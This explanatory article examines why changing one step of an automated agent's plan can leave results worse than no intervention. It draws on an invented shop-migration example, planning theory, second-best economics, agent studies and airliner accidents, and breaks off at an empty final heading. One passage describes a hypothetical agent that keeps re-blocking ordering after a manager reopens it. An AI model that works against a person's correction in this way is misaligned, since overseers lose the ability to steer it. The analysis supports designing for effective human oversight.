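# When partial human intervention in an agent's plan is worse than none

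## What is a partial intervention, and when is it worse than none?

In a partial intervention, a person changes part of what an agent is doing while the agent keeps control of the rest. An agent is any system that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as an autopilot, a warehouse robot or a language model with access to tools. The person may change the agent's plan, its next action, or the files and settings it is working with. An override is a change that replaces or cancels one of the agent's decisions.

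Changing part of an agent's plan can leave the result worse than if the person had done nothing, even when the change is sensible. The agent's later steps may rely on the part that the person changed, and they will still run if nobody adjusts them. Making the same change and adjusting the later steps can turn out far better than leaving the agent alone, so this risk is not a general argument against intervening.

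### Agents and long tasks

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defines agents as AI systems with tools that let them act, such as by running code or messaging other agents. A broader definition also includes autopilots and robots, with which people had the same problem decades earlier.

Partial interventions cause trouble mostly in long-horizon tasks, which take many dependent steps, so that early choices constrain later ones. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions, actions or exchanges with the environment needed to get from the starting state to completion. By that count, renaming a thousand files is a long task, but a person can change one of the new names without affecting the other 999. For partial interventions,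 then, the dependence between steps matters more than their number. The survey calls an agent coherent when its actions stay consistent with a single, evolving picture of the goal and the plan. It discusses agents that lose coherence by drifting or by forgetting earlier commitments, but a person who edits one step from outside can produce the same inconsistency in an agent that has forgotten nothing.

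Length in time is a separate measure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures each task in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by how long a human expert needs for it, then finds the length at which a given model succeeds half the time. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, reports that this length kept growing exponentially through 2025. As people give agents longer jobs, a person who steps in will more often find a lot of work already done and a lot still to do.

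People with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in 5 percent of its turns, and experienced users did so in about 9 percent. A turn is one stretch of work between starting and stopping. Anthropic also had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the person wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 5 percent, to change the requirements partway through. Those are natural occasions for a partial intervention. Other interruptions are not, such as the 7 percent in which the person had enough help to carry on alone. The data run from late 2025 to early 2026 and come from one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

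### Control that both sides share

In mixed-initiative control, both the person and the machine may decide what happens next. Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the term to 1970, when Carbonell applied it to a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. For teams of people and robots, they count initiative as mixed only when each side has the authority to step in and seize control from the other, so a machine that people can override but that can never take over from them does not qualify. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) describes an operator who either steers a robot by joypad or clicks on a map and lets the robot plan its own way there. Under the paper's mixed-initiative scheme, the operator and the robot's software can each switch between these two modes at any moment.

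Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the best-known early statement of how to share control well, lists twelve factors for combining automated help with direct control by the user. Several are about the user's ability to intervene, which should include starting and stopping a service easily and refining or completing what it produces. Others limit what the machine does, for example by having it do less, but do it correctly, when the user's wishes are unclear.

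Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, built his principles into LookOut, a calendar assistant. It scanned each email that a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment, depending on which had the highest expected utility. Let p be the probability that the user wants the service, b the benefit of acting when they do, and h the harm of acting when they don't. Acting is better than doing nothing when p·b exceeds (1 − p)·h, or equivalently when p is above h/(h + b). If the harm of an unwanted calendar window is a third of the benefit of a wanted one, LookOut should act rather than do nothing at any probability above one in four. Asking first usually does less harm than an unwanted action and brings less benefit than a wanted one, so it is the best choice at intermediate probabilities.

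Horvitz was working out when a machine should step into a person's work. The reverse, a person stepping into a machine's work, caused little trouble in LookOut because the system produced a draft appointment that the user could correct before saving, and no long chain of further actions depended on the draft.

Newer agents have such chains, and their makers let people intervene in them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A collaborator can add, delete and rewrite steps in the agent's plan, and can take over its work at any time. A consultant may only be able to ask for changes, after which the agent redoes the plan. This difference matters for partial interventions because a request lets the agent rework everything the change affects, while a direct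 edit may not. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent should respond when a user asks to take over.

Direct editing is already common. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes frameworks that let people add, edit or remove steps of a plan by hand. The toolkit in LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop* pauses the agent before a single action, such as writing to a file, and a reviewer can approve the action, edit it, reject it or answer in its place. The documentation advises reviewers to edit conservatively, because a large change may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach, run the tool several times or do something unexpected.

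### Four choices in an invented example

Someone who dislikes part of what an agent is doing can leave it alone, edit that part, edit it and have the rest of the plan adapted, or stop the agent. The following invented case uses round numbers to show how much the results can differ.

An online shop has an agent move its orders from an old database to a new one. The agent counts the records in the old database, and its plan then runs as follows:

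1. Block new orders.
2. Copy the counted records, which takes 30 minutes.
3. Check that the new database holds as many records as the agent counted at the start.
4. Switch the shop over to the new database.
5. Reopen ordering.
6. Erase the old database.

The shop gets 40 orders a minute. A quarter of the buyers who find ordering blocked never return, and the rest come back once the move is over. For simplicity, the example assumes that only the copying takes time.

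If the manager leaves the agent alone, 1,200 buyers find the shop closed and 300 of them never return. The move is complete.

Suppose instead that after ten minutes the manager notices no orders are coming in and reopens ordering. The shop has already lost 100 sales to the closure. Over the next 20 minutes it takes 800 orders, which all go into the old database. The agent carries on with its plan. The check passes because the agent counted before those orders came in, and the last step erases all 800.

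The agent could have adapted to the manager's change with a catch-up copy. Just before the switch, it would block ordering for one minute, copy whatever had come in since the start, and check the copy against a fresh count. Blocking orders would turn away 40 buyers, ten of whom would never return, so the loss would come to 110 sales.

The manager could also have stopped the agent at ten minutes and reopened ordering on the old database. That would have lost 100 sales, the fewest of any option, but the database would still not have been moved. If the shop still needs the move and runs the same plan another night, it loses another 300 sales.

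| Choice | Sales lost to the closure | Orders erased | Total | Move complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent alone | 300 | 0 | 300 | Yes |
| Reopen ordering, change nothing else | 100 | 800 | 900 | Yes |
| Reopen ordering and add a catch-up copy | 110 | 0 | 110 | Yes |
| Stop at ten minutes | 100 | 0 | 100 | No |

The total counts each erased order as one lost sale. This understates the harm the manager caused, because those 800 customers believe their goods are on the way.

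Reopening ordering without the catch-up copy is worse than leaving the agent alone, at whatever minute of the copying the manager does it, because each minute of open ordering saves ten sales but adds forty orders that the agent will erase. With the catch-up copy, reopening is better than leaving the agent alone at any point in the first 29 minutes.

### Two comparisons

Write V for the value of how things turn out under each choice, counting the finished work, any damage on the way and the person's own time. The result that the agent would have reached if left alone is the no-intervention baseline. An edit is worse than none when

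V(edit alone) < V(no intervention).

The interaction loss is the value that goes missing because nobody adapted the rest of the plan to the edit:

interaction loss = V(edit with the rest adapted) − V(edit alone).

In the shop, counting each lost sale as −1, the bare edit is worth −900 and the baseline −300, so the edit is worse than none by 600 sales. With the rest of the plan adapted, reopening would have been worth −110, a gain of 190 sales over the baseline. The interaction loss is the difference between the adapted plan and the bare edit, −110 − (−900) = 790, and subtracting it from the gain of 190 gives the net loss of 600. In general, a good edit is worse than none exactly when its interaction loss is larger than the gain it would have brought in an adapted plan. When the steps are independent, there is nothing to adapt, so the interaction loss is zero and the result depends only on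 the edit itself.

Economists study a closely related problem, called the problem of the second best. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one of the conditions for an optimum cannot be met, it may be best to depart from the others as well. Fixing one part of an interdependent system while leaving the rest unchanged can make the overall result worse.

Both comparisons need care. The size of the interaction loss depends on which adaptation we consider, and a clumsier fix than the catch-up copy would give a smaller loss. The baseline is whatever the agent would have done without the intervention, which may be very bad. If the agent had been about to erase the only copy of the shop's records, almost any interruption would have been better.

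Outside invented examples, nobody sees how the same job turns out both with and without an intervention, so researchers have to run it more than once. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) ran language-model agents on a set of tasks, first alone and then with a critic, a second model that stepped in when it predicted failure. The critic either undid the agent's latest action or added a warning. Tasks that the agent failed alone but completed with the critic counted as recoveries, and tasks that went the other way counted as disruptions. If an agent alone fails a share p of its tasks, and the critic recovers a share r of those failures and disrupts a share d of the successes, the success rate changes by p·r − (1 − p)·d. This is Horvitz's sum again, with recoveries as the benefit and disruptions as the harm.

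The critic was good at telling failing runs from successful ones, but its interventions greatly lowered one agent's success rate. On questions that require facts from several documents, the model MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64 percent of the time alone and between 35 and 39 percent with the critic intervening. On simulated household chores, which the agents nearly always failed, the smaller model Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 5.8 to 8.6 percent under the better form of warning. These results show that an intervener can be right about where an agent is heading and still make the result worse, though the critic was a program, so they don't measure how often people do harm. The design compares V(edit alone) with V(no intervention). Measuring interaction loss as well would require a third run of each task, with the intervention in place and the later steps adapted to it.

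### Three kinds of harm

An override may end badly because the edit itself was a mistake. Suppose the manager tells the agent to leave customers' addresses out of the copy, wrongly believing that the delivery system holds them. However the other steps are adapted, the value of that edit remains below the baseline.

Reopening the shop did a different kind of harm. The manager was right to want the closure over, because it was losing the shop ten sales a minute, but the move included steps that worked only while the shop was closed. Reopening with a catch-up copy was the best way to finish the move, but the manager could easily conclude from the nine hundred lost sales alone that nobody should have touched the block on orders.

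Stepping in also takes time and attention, whatever the person decides. If the agent pauses the copying for five minutes while the manager reads through the plan, ordering stays blocked and the shop loses another 50 sales, even if the manager changes nothing. Jiang and Arkin also call the handoff of control a point of vulnerability, and cite hospitals, where errors in handing over patients have contributed to preventable injuries and deaths. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve after an agent repeatedly asks them for permission.

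## How does changing one step make the rest of a plan wrong?

When the manager reopened ordering, the damage came from steps the manager hadn't changed. An edit can spoil unchanged steps in four ways: it can remove a condition they need, use up their time or resources, make the agent's record of the world out of date, or prompt the agent to work against the edit. A single edit may do several of these, as the manager's did.

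### Broken preconditions

Researchers in automated planning describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true before it, and its effects, the facts it makes true or false. When one action (the producer) makes a condition true and a later action (the consumer) needs it, the planner records the producer, the condition and the consumer as a causal link. Any action that makes the condition false is a threat to the link if it could happen between the producer and the consumer. Austin Tate introduced causal links in 1977 for a planner called NONLIN.

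In partial-order planning, the planner leaves the order of two steps open until there is a reason to set it. One such reason is a threat, an action that could undo a condition that one step (the producer) creates and another (the consumer) needs. The textbook section *Partial-Order Planning* explains that the threatening action has to come either before the producer or after the consumer.

In the shop's plan, blocking new orders secures the condition that the old database has taken no orders since the copy began. Three later steps need that condition:

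- The check compares the copy with a count from the start of the job, so it is informative only while that count is still right.
- The switch leaves behind any order that is in the old database but not in the copy.
- The erasure destroys whatever the switch left behind.

Reopening ordering after ten minutes falls between the block and all three of these steps, so it threatens three links. The plan itself reopens ordering at step 5, before the erasure, but this does no harm because the shop is by then writing orders to the new database. In effect, the manager moved step 5 ahead of the switch. The catch-up copy repairs the plan by adding a new producer. Once it has run, the old database has taken no orders since the latest copy, which is all the three later steps need.

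A planner would have caught this threat, because it tests every action it adds against the links already in the plan. The manager's action came after planning ended, and nobody tested it. Classical planners also assume that only the agent's own actions change the world, which is false when someone overrides a step.

Those planners treat an action as impossible when its preconditions are false. Real commands often run anyway. The command that erases a database will run whether or not a copy of the orders exists elsewhere. If the switch had stopped with an error because the two databases differed, the move would have been unfinished but the 800 orders would have been safe. The loss was so large because the later steps could still run without the condition that made them safe.

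### Lost timing and shared resources

A causal link records which condition must hold between which steps, but not how long anything takes. An edit that only makes a step slower can therefore cause harm.

Suppose a supplier's program updates the shop's stock levels 45 minutes after the copying starts. In the original plan, the move is over by then, so the update goes to the new database. But ten minutes into the copying, the manager notices the website is loading slowly and halves the copying speed. The remaining 20 minutes of copying now take 40, so it ends at minute 50. The update goes to the old database too late to be copied, and the last step erases it. The check still passes, because the supplier's program changed existing records without adding any. The shop loses sales to the longer closure and now also offers goods it does not have.

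Steps can also compete for something limited, such as disk space, money or a quota of requests to an outside service. If the manager adds the product photographs to the copy, the new disk may run out of room before the last records are copied, even though neither the photographs nor the records depend on the other. A planner can foresee this only if its model of the task includes the amount of free space.

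### Stale beliefs

The agent's count of the old database was correct when the agent made it, but the manager's edit made it wrong. This outdated count is a separate fault from the broken precondition. If the agent had counted again before the switch, it would have found that orders were missing from the copy, even though the block on ordering had still failed.

Stale beliefs can also do harm when every later step is still possible. If the manager moves the new database to a faster machine halfway through, the agent can still finish the job, but the address it noted at the start no longer works.

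*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) defines a language-model agent's observation as stale if it is still in the text the model works from but no longer matches what a fresh reading would return. In the paper's example, an agent reads that free shipping starts at an order value of 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent still answers that an order of 60 does not qualify.

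The experiment tested three models on 40 questions whose answers were in a set of files. A program changed a decisive fact before the agent read it and restored the original right afterwards, so the agent's copy was wrong even though the file was correct again. The experiment also tested three remedies.

| What the agent got | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that never changed | 40 | 40 | 40 |
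| Changed files, no help | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| An alert naming the changed file | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The exact changes, which it had to view before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Automatic correction or removal of the old text | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The scores show that a bare alert is a weak remedy. It barely changed the average number of steps the agents took, which suggests that they seldom reread the file. The scores do not measure how often edits by real people cause such errors, because every question depended on a fact that the program had altered.

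An agent that learns of an edit also has to work out what else the edit makes untrue. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 400 scenarios in which new information conflicted with a stored memory about a user. The models struggled to recognise when a change in one part of the user's situation should invalidate related memories. In the shop, an agent that is told "ordering is open again" still has to infer that its count is wrong.

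### Opposed correction

Some agents maintain a condition as well as carry out steps. A thermostat measures the difference between the actual and chosen temperatures and acts to reduce it. If someone opens a window to air a stuffy room, the thermostat turns up the heating because its sensor can't distinguish a deliberate change from a disturbance.

Suppose the shop's agent checks every few minutes that ordering is still blocked, and blocks it again if it isn't. The manager reopens ordering at minute ten and the agent closes it at minute twelve. In those two minutes the old database takes 80 orders, which the last step will erase. The closure now loses 280 sales rather than 300, so the total loss is 360, which is 60 more than if the manager had done nothing. Each time the manager tries again and the agent responds as quickly, the loss grows by another 60. The agent can block ordering again,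 but the old database has already taken orders that the block was meant to keep out.

The agent's information about ordering is up to date here, since it detects the change within two minutes. It lacks only the reason for the change. Autopilots have countered their pilots' inputs in the same way.

### When steps add up and when they interact

Broken preconditions, lost time and stale beliefs have something in common: how good it is to do one step in a certain way depends on how the agent does the others. Let x₁ to xₙ stand for the ways in which the agent carries out the n steps of a plan. If the plan's value is a sum of separate step values,

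V = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ),

then a change to step 1 alone changes V by v₁(new) − v₁(old), whatever the other steps are. Mathematicians call such a function additively separable. Under this condition, improving one step cannot make the whole worse.

If the steps interact, it can. Take a plan with two steps, each of which the agent can do in an old way or a new way:

| | Second step old | Second step new |
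|---|---|---|
| First step old | 8 | 3 |
| First step new | 3 | 10 |

Changing both steps gains 2, and changing either one alone loses 5. Adding a separate value for each step could not produce these numbers, because changing the first step would then have the same effect in both columns. Here it subtracts 5 in one and adds 7 in the other. In the terms used for the shop, the edit would gain 2 in an adapted plan, but its interaction loss is 10 − 3 = 7, so the net loss is 5.

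Steps can interact without making a partial change harmful. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) describes a patient taking two medicines that strengthen each other, so the benefit of each depends on the dose of the other. More of either medicine is always better up to the full dose, so a patient who raises only one dose still benefits.

The shop's own figures make a lopsided table, with sales lost written as negative numbers:

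| | Single copy | Catch-up copy added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering closed during the copying | −300 | −310 |
| Ordering open during the copying | −900 | −110 |

Adding a catch-up copy while ordering stays closed loses only ten more sales, because the closure lasts one minute longer. A manager who first arranges the catch-up copy and then reopens ordering therefore never falls far below the baseline. Reopening ordering first is much riskier, because the catch-up copy must then be in place before the switch. In the table of 8s and 3s, neither step can safely be changed first, and the only good change is to both steps together.

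### The same result in economics

Lipsey and Lancaster's theory of second best deals with such interactions among quantities that can vary continuously. They consider an economy that makes n goods. A function F gives the total welfare from any combination of amounts, and a constraint G = 0 describes which combinations the economy can produce. Write Fᵢ and Gᵢ for the effect on F and G of slightly more of good i. At the best point, every good i satisfies

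Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ.

The left side is the rate at which people could swap good i for good n with no change in welfare, and the right side is the rate at which producers can turn one into the other.

Now suppose that something, such as a tax or a monopoly, keeps the two sides unequal for good 1, so that F₁/Fₙ = k·G₁/Gₙ with k different from 1. Lipsey and Lancaster look for the best point again with this extra constraint. As Wiens restates their proof, the condition for each other good becomes

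Fᵢ/Fₙ = (Gᵢ/Gₙ)·Bᵢ,

where Bᵢ reflects how changes in the amounts of goods i and n affect the constraint on good 1. Economists later showed that the old conditions remain right only if F and G meet strict separability requirements. Otherwise, the settings that were best for the other goods usually no longer are. The two-by-two table gives the idea in miniature. If the second step is stuck in the old way, the best choice for the first step is also the old way, even though the new way belongs to the best plan overall.

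In *Generality versus Context Specificity*, Lipsey works through an example with three goods that consumers value equally, one of which carries a 10 percent tax that nobody can remove. The best tax on a second good is then 4.8 percent, and abolishing a tax on it that is below 9.8 percent makes people worse off. Abolishing the tax helps by drawing buyers from the untaxed good, which people were buying too much of, but it hurts by drawing others from the good that is still taxed, which people were already buying too little of.

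Under the theorem, piecemeal change can help as well as harm. In the same example, abolishing a 20 percent tax on the second good makes people better off. Lipsey concludes that there is no general presumption for or against changing one thing at a time, and that deciding requires knowledge of the particular case. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, points out that the theorem concerns the rates at which quantities trade off against each other, and that where total value is a sum of separate goods, getting as much value as possible from each is still the right aim. The proof also assumes continuous quantities, so it does not apply directly to steps that an agent either takes or skips.

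The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts use mathematics that does cover such choices. In their terms, activities are complements if doing more of some of them raises the return to doing more of the others. For two steps that can each be old or new, this means that

V(new, old) − V(old, old) ≤ V(new, new) − V(old, new).

In the two-by-two table, the left side is −5 and the right side is 7, so the steps are complements. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, note that in such a system, each change can make the result worse on its own even if making all the changes together improves it. They use this to explain why companies outside Japan often failed when they copied one or two Japanese business practices, while some that adopted many at once succeeded. This explanation is an interpretation and isn't based on a formal model of the Japanese economy.

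When steps are complements, changing only some of them can make the result worse, but it doesn't always. If both mixtures in the table scored 8.5, the steps would still be complements, and each change would be worth making alone. *Complementaries in the Age of the App* (Klein, 2012) quotes a passage in which Milgrom and Roberts say that changing only a few elements "may even have negative payoffs", but that coordinating just the general direction of a change can keep most of its benefits. Klein also mentions an apparent exception, the market for phone apps, which grew very quickly without obvious matching changes in contracts and company organisation.

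Complementarity makes it hard for separate decision-makers to reach the better arrangement. Starting from 8, anyone who controls one step loses by changing it alone. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Matrix of Change* concludes that managers have to coordinate the parts of a new system rather than leave each part to adopt it separately. In a partial intervention, the person has changed one step and the agent controls the others, so a good result may depend on the agent learning what changed and why.

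### Loosely coupled plans and agents that replan

Many plans, such as renaming a thousand files, are closer to the simple sum than the shop's plan is. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, accepts that his theory does not apply to parts of an economy that do not interact, though he knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases of such parts. They are easier to find in an agent's work, because whoever sets up the task can often divide it into independent parts.

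A shared limit can connect steps that look independent. Suppose an agent has to rename a set of files before a nightly backup. If a person adds slow extra work to the first hundred files, the last hundred may not get renamed. An agent can also undo a person's correction when the files don't depend on each other at all. If it ends by checking every name against its naming rule, it will change the corrected name back.

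Other agents choose each action from the current state, so they have no fixed later steps that an edit could make wrong. Before the switch, such an agent would compare the two databases, find 800 orders missing from the copy, and add them. A broken precondition then means some extra work, unless the agent has already done something irreversible. For example, if the manager decides to cancel the move after the agent has erased the old database, replanning can't restore it.

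Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, provide some evidence that working from the current state avoids serious errors. Their agents repeated tasks in simulated apps, such as paying a friend whose phone number the user had given. Between sessions, a program changed the apps' data without notifying the agents, for instance by giving that number to someone else. Among agents that reused what they remembered, the success rate fell from 83 percent to 18 percent, and they took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target. Agents that solved each task afresh took one such action and succeeded 69 percent of the time.

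Solving everything afresh is expensive, however. A third group of agents stored the facts each remembered answer depended on, and checked them against the live data before reusing the answer. They succeeded 71 percent of the time, also with a single action on a wrong target, and each success cost about a quarter less than solving afresh. The stored facts act as causal links, since they record what must remain true for the answer to be usable. The changes happened between sessions, not during a task, so the figures are only a rough guide to what replanning achieves after an override.

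Replanning cannot recover lost time or used-up resources. The agent can find the best plan for the remaining hours or disk space, but that plan may still be worse than the one it would have completed if left alone.

Outdated beliefs also carry over when an agent replans, so the new plan repeats the old mistake unless the agent checks the current state of its environment again. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested worked one action at a time and could reread any file before answering, yet one model still got 25 of the 40 questions wrong.

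Frequent replanning can make matters worse when a correction conflicts with the agent's goal. An agent that checks the current state more often will notice sooner that ordering is open, and if its goal still includes a closed shop, its new plan will begin by closing the shop. To make the edit last, the manager also has to change the goal by telling the agent that ordering should stay open while it copies.

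## What do accidents show about overriding part of an automated system?

The best-documented partial interventions come from airliners, because their recorders store what the pilots and the automation did and what was said in the cockpit. An airliner has several automated systems that depend on one another, and a pilot can override one while the others keep running. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, the autothrottle sets the engine thrust, and the flight director shows the pilot how to steer to stay on the selected path.

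### Automation surprises

Each system has modes, which are settings that determine what it controls and how it responds to input. Pushing on the control wheel may disconnect an autopilot in one mode and leave it connected in another. A pilot who has lost track of the mode can easily do something that would have been right in a different one.

Woods and Sarter (1998) sum up their studies of pilots and cockpit automation in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. An automation surprise, a term they take from a 1997 chapter they wrote with Billings, occurs when the automation does something the crew didn't expect or fails to do something they did. The trouble starts earlier, when the crew's idea of what the system will do stops matching its actual settings. Crews seldom notice the mismatch from the displays. They usually find out when the aircraft does something odd,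 such as flying through an altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then they may have little time to recover.

One cause of the mismatch is an indirect mode change, in which the system changes its own mode because of its internal logic, the conditions it senses or how it interprets a pilot's action. The last of these matters most for overrides, because a pilot who means to change one thing may unintentionally trigger a second change.

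Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well pilots understood such interactions. Twenty airline pilots each flew a one-hour trip in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown the type in service, and six were finishing training on it. Just before takeoff, Sarter and Woods asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers back up after a pilot pulls them to idle, so the pilot also has to disconnect it.

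Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. They described pulling the levers back, reversing the thrust and braking. When the researchers asked directly about the autothrottle, three pilots realised what they had missed, and two were unsure but suggested holding the levers back by hand. Of the four who had mentioned disconnecting it, one did not know why it was necessary. The question tested what pilots knew, and some of the 16 might have reacted in time if they had felt the levers move.

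Some pilots also had trouble switching the automation off completely. Late in the flight, the researchers asked them how to leave the automatic approach mode, as a crew might have to if a controller ordered a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft. Seven pilots knew no way to do it, and another seven suggested a mix of correct and incorrect methods. Only three named all three correct methods.

Holding the thrust levers by hand has failed on an airline flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes an Air France Boeing 747 that was landing in Tahiti in 1993. Its automation began a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons a landing and climbs away. The pilot held the levers back and landed. During the landing one lever slipped from the pilot's hand, and the automation ran that engine up to full forward thrust while others were in reverse. The aircraft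 veered off the runway into a lagoon. Everyone got out, four with minor injuries.

### Pushing against an autopilot

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. Two surfaces on the tail raise or lower an A300's nose. The elevator moves when the pilot pushes or pulls the control wheel. The stabiliser, which is about three times as large, tilts more slowly to balance the aircraft so the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling. Normally the two stay closely aligned. If they point in opposite directions, the stabiliser can overpower the elevator.

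The flight history in the *Nagoya Accident Report*, by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, and a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB (1994), show how the two surfaces came to oppose each other:

1. At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the lever that starts a go-around. Thrust increased, and the aircraft levelled off above its approach path.
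2. The captain noticed and told the first officer to disengage it. The first officer pushed the wheel forward to get back down to the path.
3. Still pushing, the crew engaged both autopilots. The flight director was in go-around mode, so the autopilots engaged in that mode too.
4. The autopilots tilted the stabiliser to raise the nose. In 18 seconds it reached its limit. The first officer tried the switches that move the stabiliser in manual flight, but they do nothing while an autopilot is engaged.
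5. About 12 seconds later, the first officer disconnected the autopilots. The stabiliser stayed where it was, and the first officer told the captain, "I still cannot push it down."
6. At about 570 feet, with the speed falling, an automatic protection against stalling applied full thrust. The engines hang below the wings, so the extra thrust raised the nose further.
7. The captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward, then gave up the landing and added thrust to climb away. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

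Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

This was opposed correction, as with the thermostat and the open window, but the autopilots countered the push by moving the stabiliser, a stronger control surface than the one the first officer was moving. For a while the push seemed to work, and the NTSB notes that it brought the aircraft close to its proper approach path. But the danger was growing as the autopilots kept moving the stabiliser. Its indicators were outside the pilots' forward view, and the sound that accompanies its movement in manual flight does not play when an autopilot moves it.

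If the first officer had let go of the wheel at step 3, the autopilots would probably have flown the go-around, and the crew could have made a second approach. This is an inference from the mode's purpose and the NTSB's finding that no engine, control system or part of the structure had failed. The evidence that disconnecting would have helped is more direct. According to the FAA's case study, investigators believed that a crew who fully understood the system would have disengaged the autopilot and flown on by hand, avoiding the accident. The NTSB judged that the accident would probably not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected when the pilot pushed the wheel, or if an alert had shown that the stabiliser was moving.

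The timing of the disconnection matters. The first officer did eventually disconnect the autopilots, but by then the crew also had to move the stabiliser back, and they did not know it was out of place. In Helsinki in 1989, the captain of another A300 had accidentally triggered the same lever, pushed against the autopilot and then disconnected it. When the captain later added thrust, the nose rose by more than 35 degrees and the speed dropped to 94 knots. The captain then turned the stabiliser's trim wheel by hand and recovered.

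At Moscow in 1991, a controller told the crew of an Interflug Airbus A310 to go around. They selected go-around mode with a target altitude of 2,260 feet, so the autopilot was flying the manoeuvre they intended. The pilot pushed on the wheel only to make the climb less steep, but the autopilot countered by moving the stabiliser to its nose-up limit. As the aircraft passed 1,500 feet, the autopilot changed mode and the pilot's continued push disconnected it, but the crew believed it was still engaged.

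With high thrust and the stabiliser at its limit, the nose rose to about 88 degrees, the speed fell to 30 knots, and the aircraft stalled. It dived and then climbed steeply again. The FAA describes four such cycles and the NTSB three severe pitch-ups. The crew regained control after they reduced thrust in a dive and then unintentionally moved the stabiliser. If the pilot had not pushed, the autopilot would probably have climbed to the selected altitude and levelled off, though this too is an inference from the settings. The disconnection was itself an indirect mode change, and it made things worse because it removed the autopilot but left the stabiliser where the autopilot had put it.

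The A300's operating manual explained that pilots could push against a connected autopilot to protect themselves if it behaved abnormally. It also warned that the autopilot would keep moving the stabiliser, and told pilots to disconnect it rather than change the aircraft's path by hand. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) lists the crew's poor understanding of the override among twelve causes, and says that unclear descriptions in the manual contributed to that misunderstanding. The other causes include poor coordination between the pilots and the captain's delay in taking over.

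### Turning off speed control by accident

The A300's autopilot kept control of the stabiliser when a pilot overrode it. The Boeing 777's autothrottle gives up control instead. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator, explains that pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle before temporarily changing the thrust. On newer ones, the autothrottle detects the pilot moving the levers and enters a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.

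On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines 777 was approaching San Francisco in good weather. The pilot flying was a captain training on the 777, with an instructor in the other seat. They had managed the descent badly and were too high. *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (NTSB, 2014) describes what happened next.

To get down faster, the pilot selected a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that less than a minute earlier, the pilot had set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft therefore began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, and the autothrottle went into HOLD. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

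At 500 feet, the aircraft had slowed to 137 knots, the right speed for the approach, but the thrust levers were still at idle and nothing would stop the speed from dropping further. According to the slides in the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the instructor called out the speed and added thrust at 90 feet, when the aircraft was down to 110 knots. It was too late to climb away, and the tail struck a seawall. Three of the 291 passengers died.

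Stopping the climb was sensible for a crew who wanted to land, but the rest of the approach relied on the autothrottle to keep the speed at 137 knots, and after the override it was no longer doing so. William Bramble, who worked on the investigation with Cox, said the pilot expected the autothrottle to resume controlling the speed after the manual override. The pilot also thought it would always add thrust if the aircraft became too slow. The 777 has such a protection, but it does not work in HOLD mode. These beliefs affected where the crew looked. The instructor missed the low speed for about 17 seconds, and the pilot flying for at least 24.

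Switching off more of the automation would have left the aircraft better protected. According to the trade publisher Informa Markets, a completely disconnected autothrottle on the 777 will switch itself on and add thrust when the speed gets too low, but one that is still connected and in HOLD will not. The NTSB says the autothrottle would also have changed mode and held 137 knots if both flight directors had been off at the same time. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of turning both off on a visual approach and then turning the instructor's back on, but on this flight the two were never off together.

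That would have prevented the loss of speed, but it would not necessarily have saved the flight. The aircraft was also descending at about 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the right path. The NTSB says the crew should have begun a go-around at 500 feet because of the descent rate and the idle thrust. Its statement of the probable cause lists the mismanaged descent first, followed by the unintended loss of speed control, the poor monitoring and the late go-around. If the crew had left the automation alone, the aircraft would probably have climbed towards 3,000 feet and they would have had to abandon the landing. This is an inference from the settings, not an NTSB finding.

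### When two crews follow different instructions

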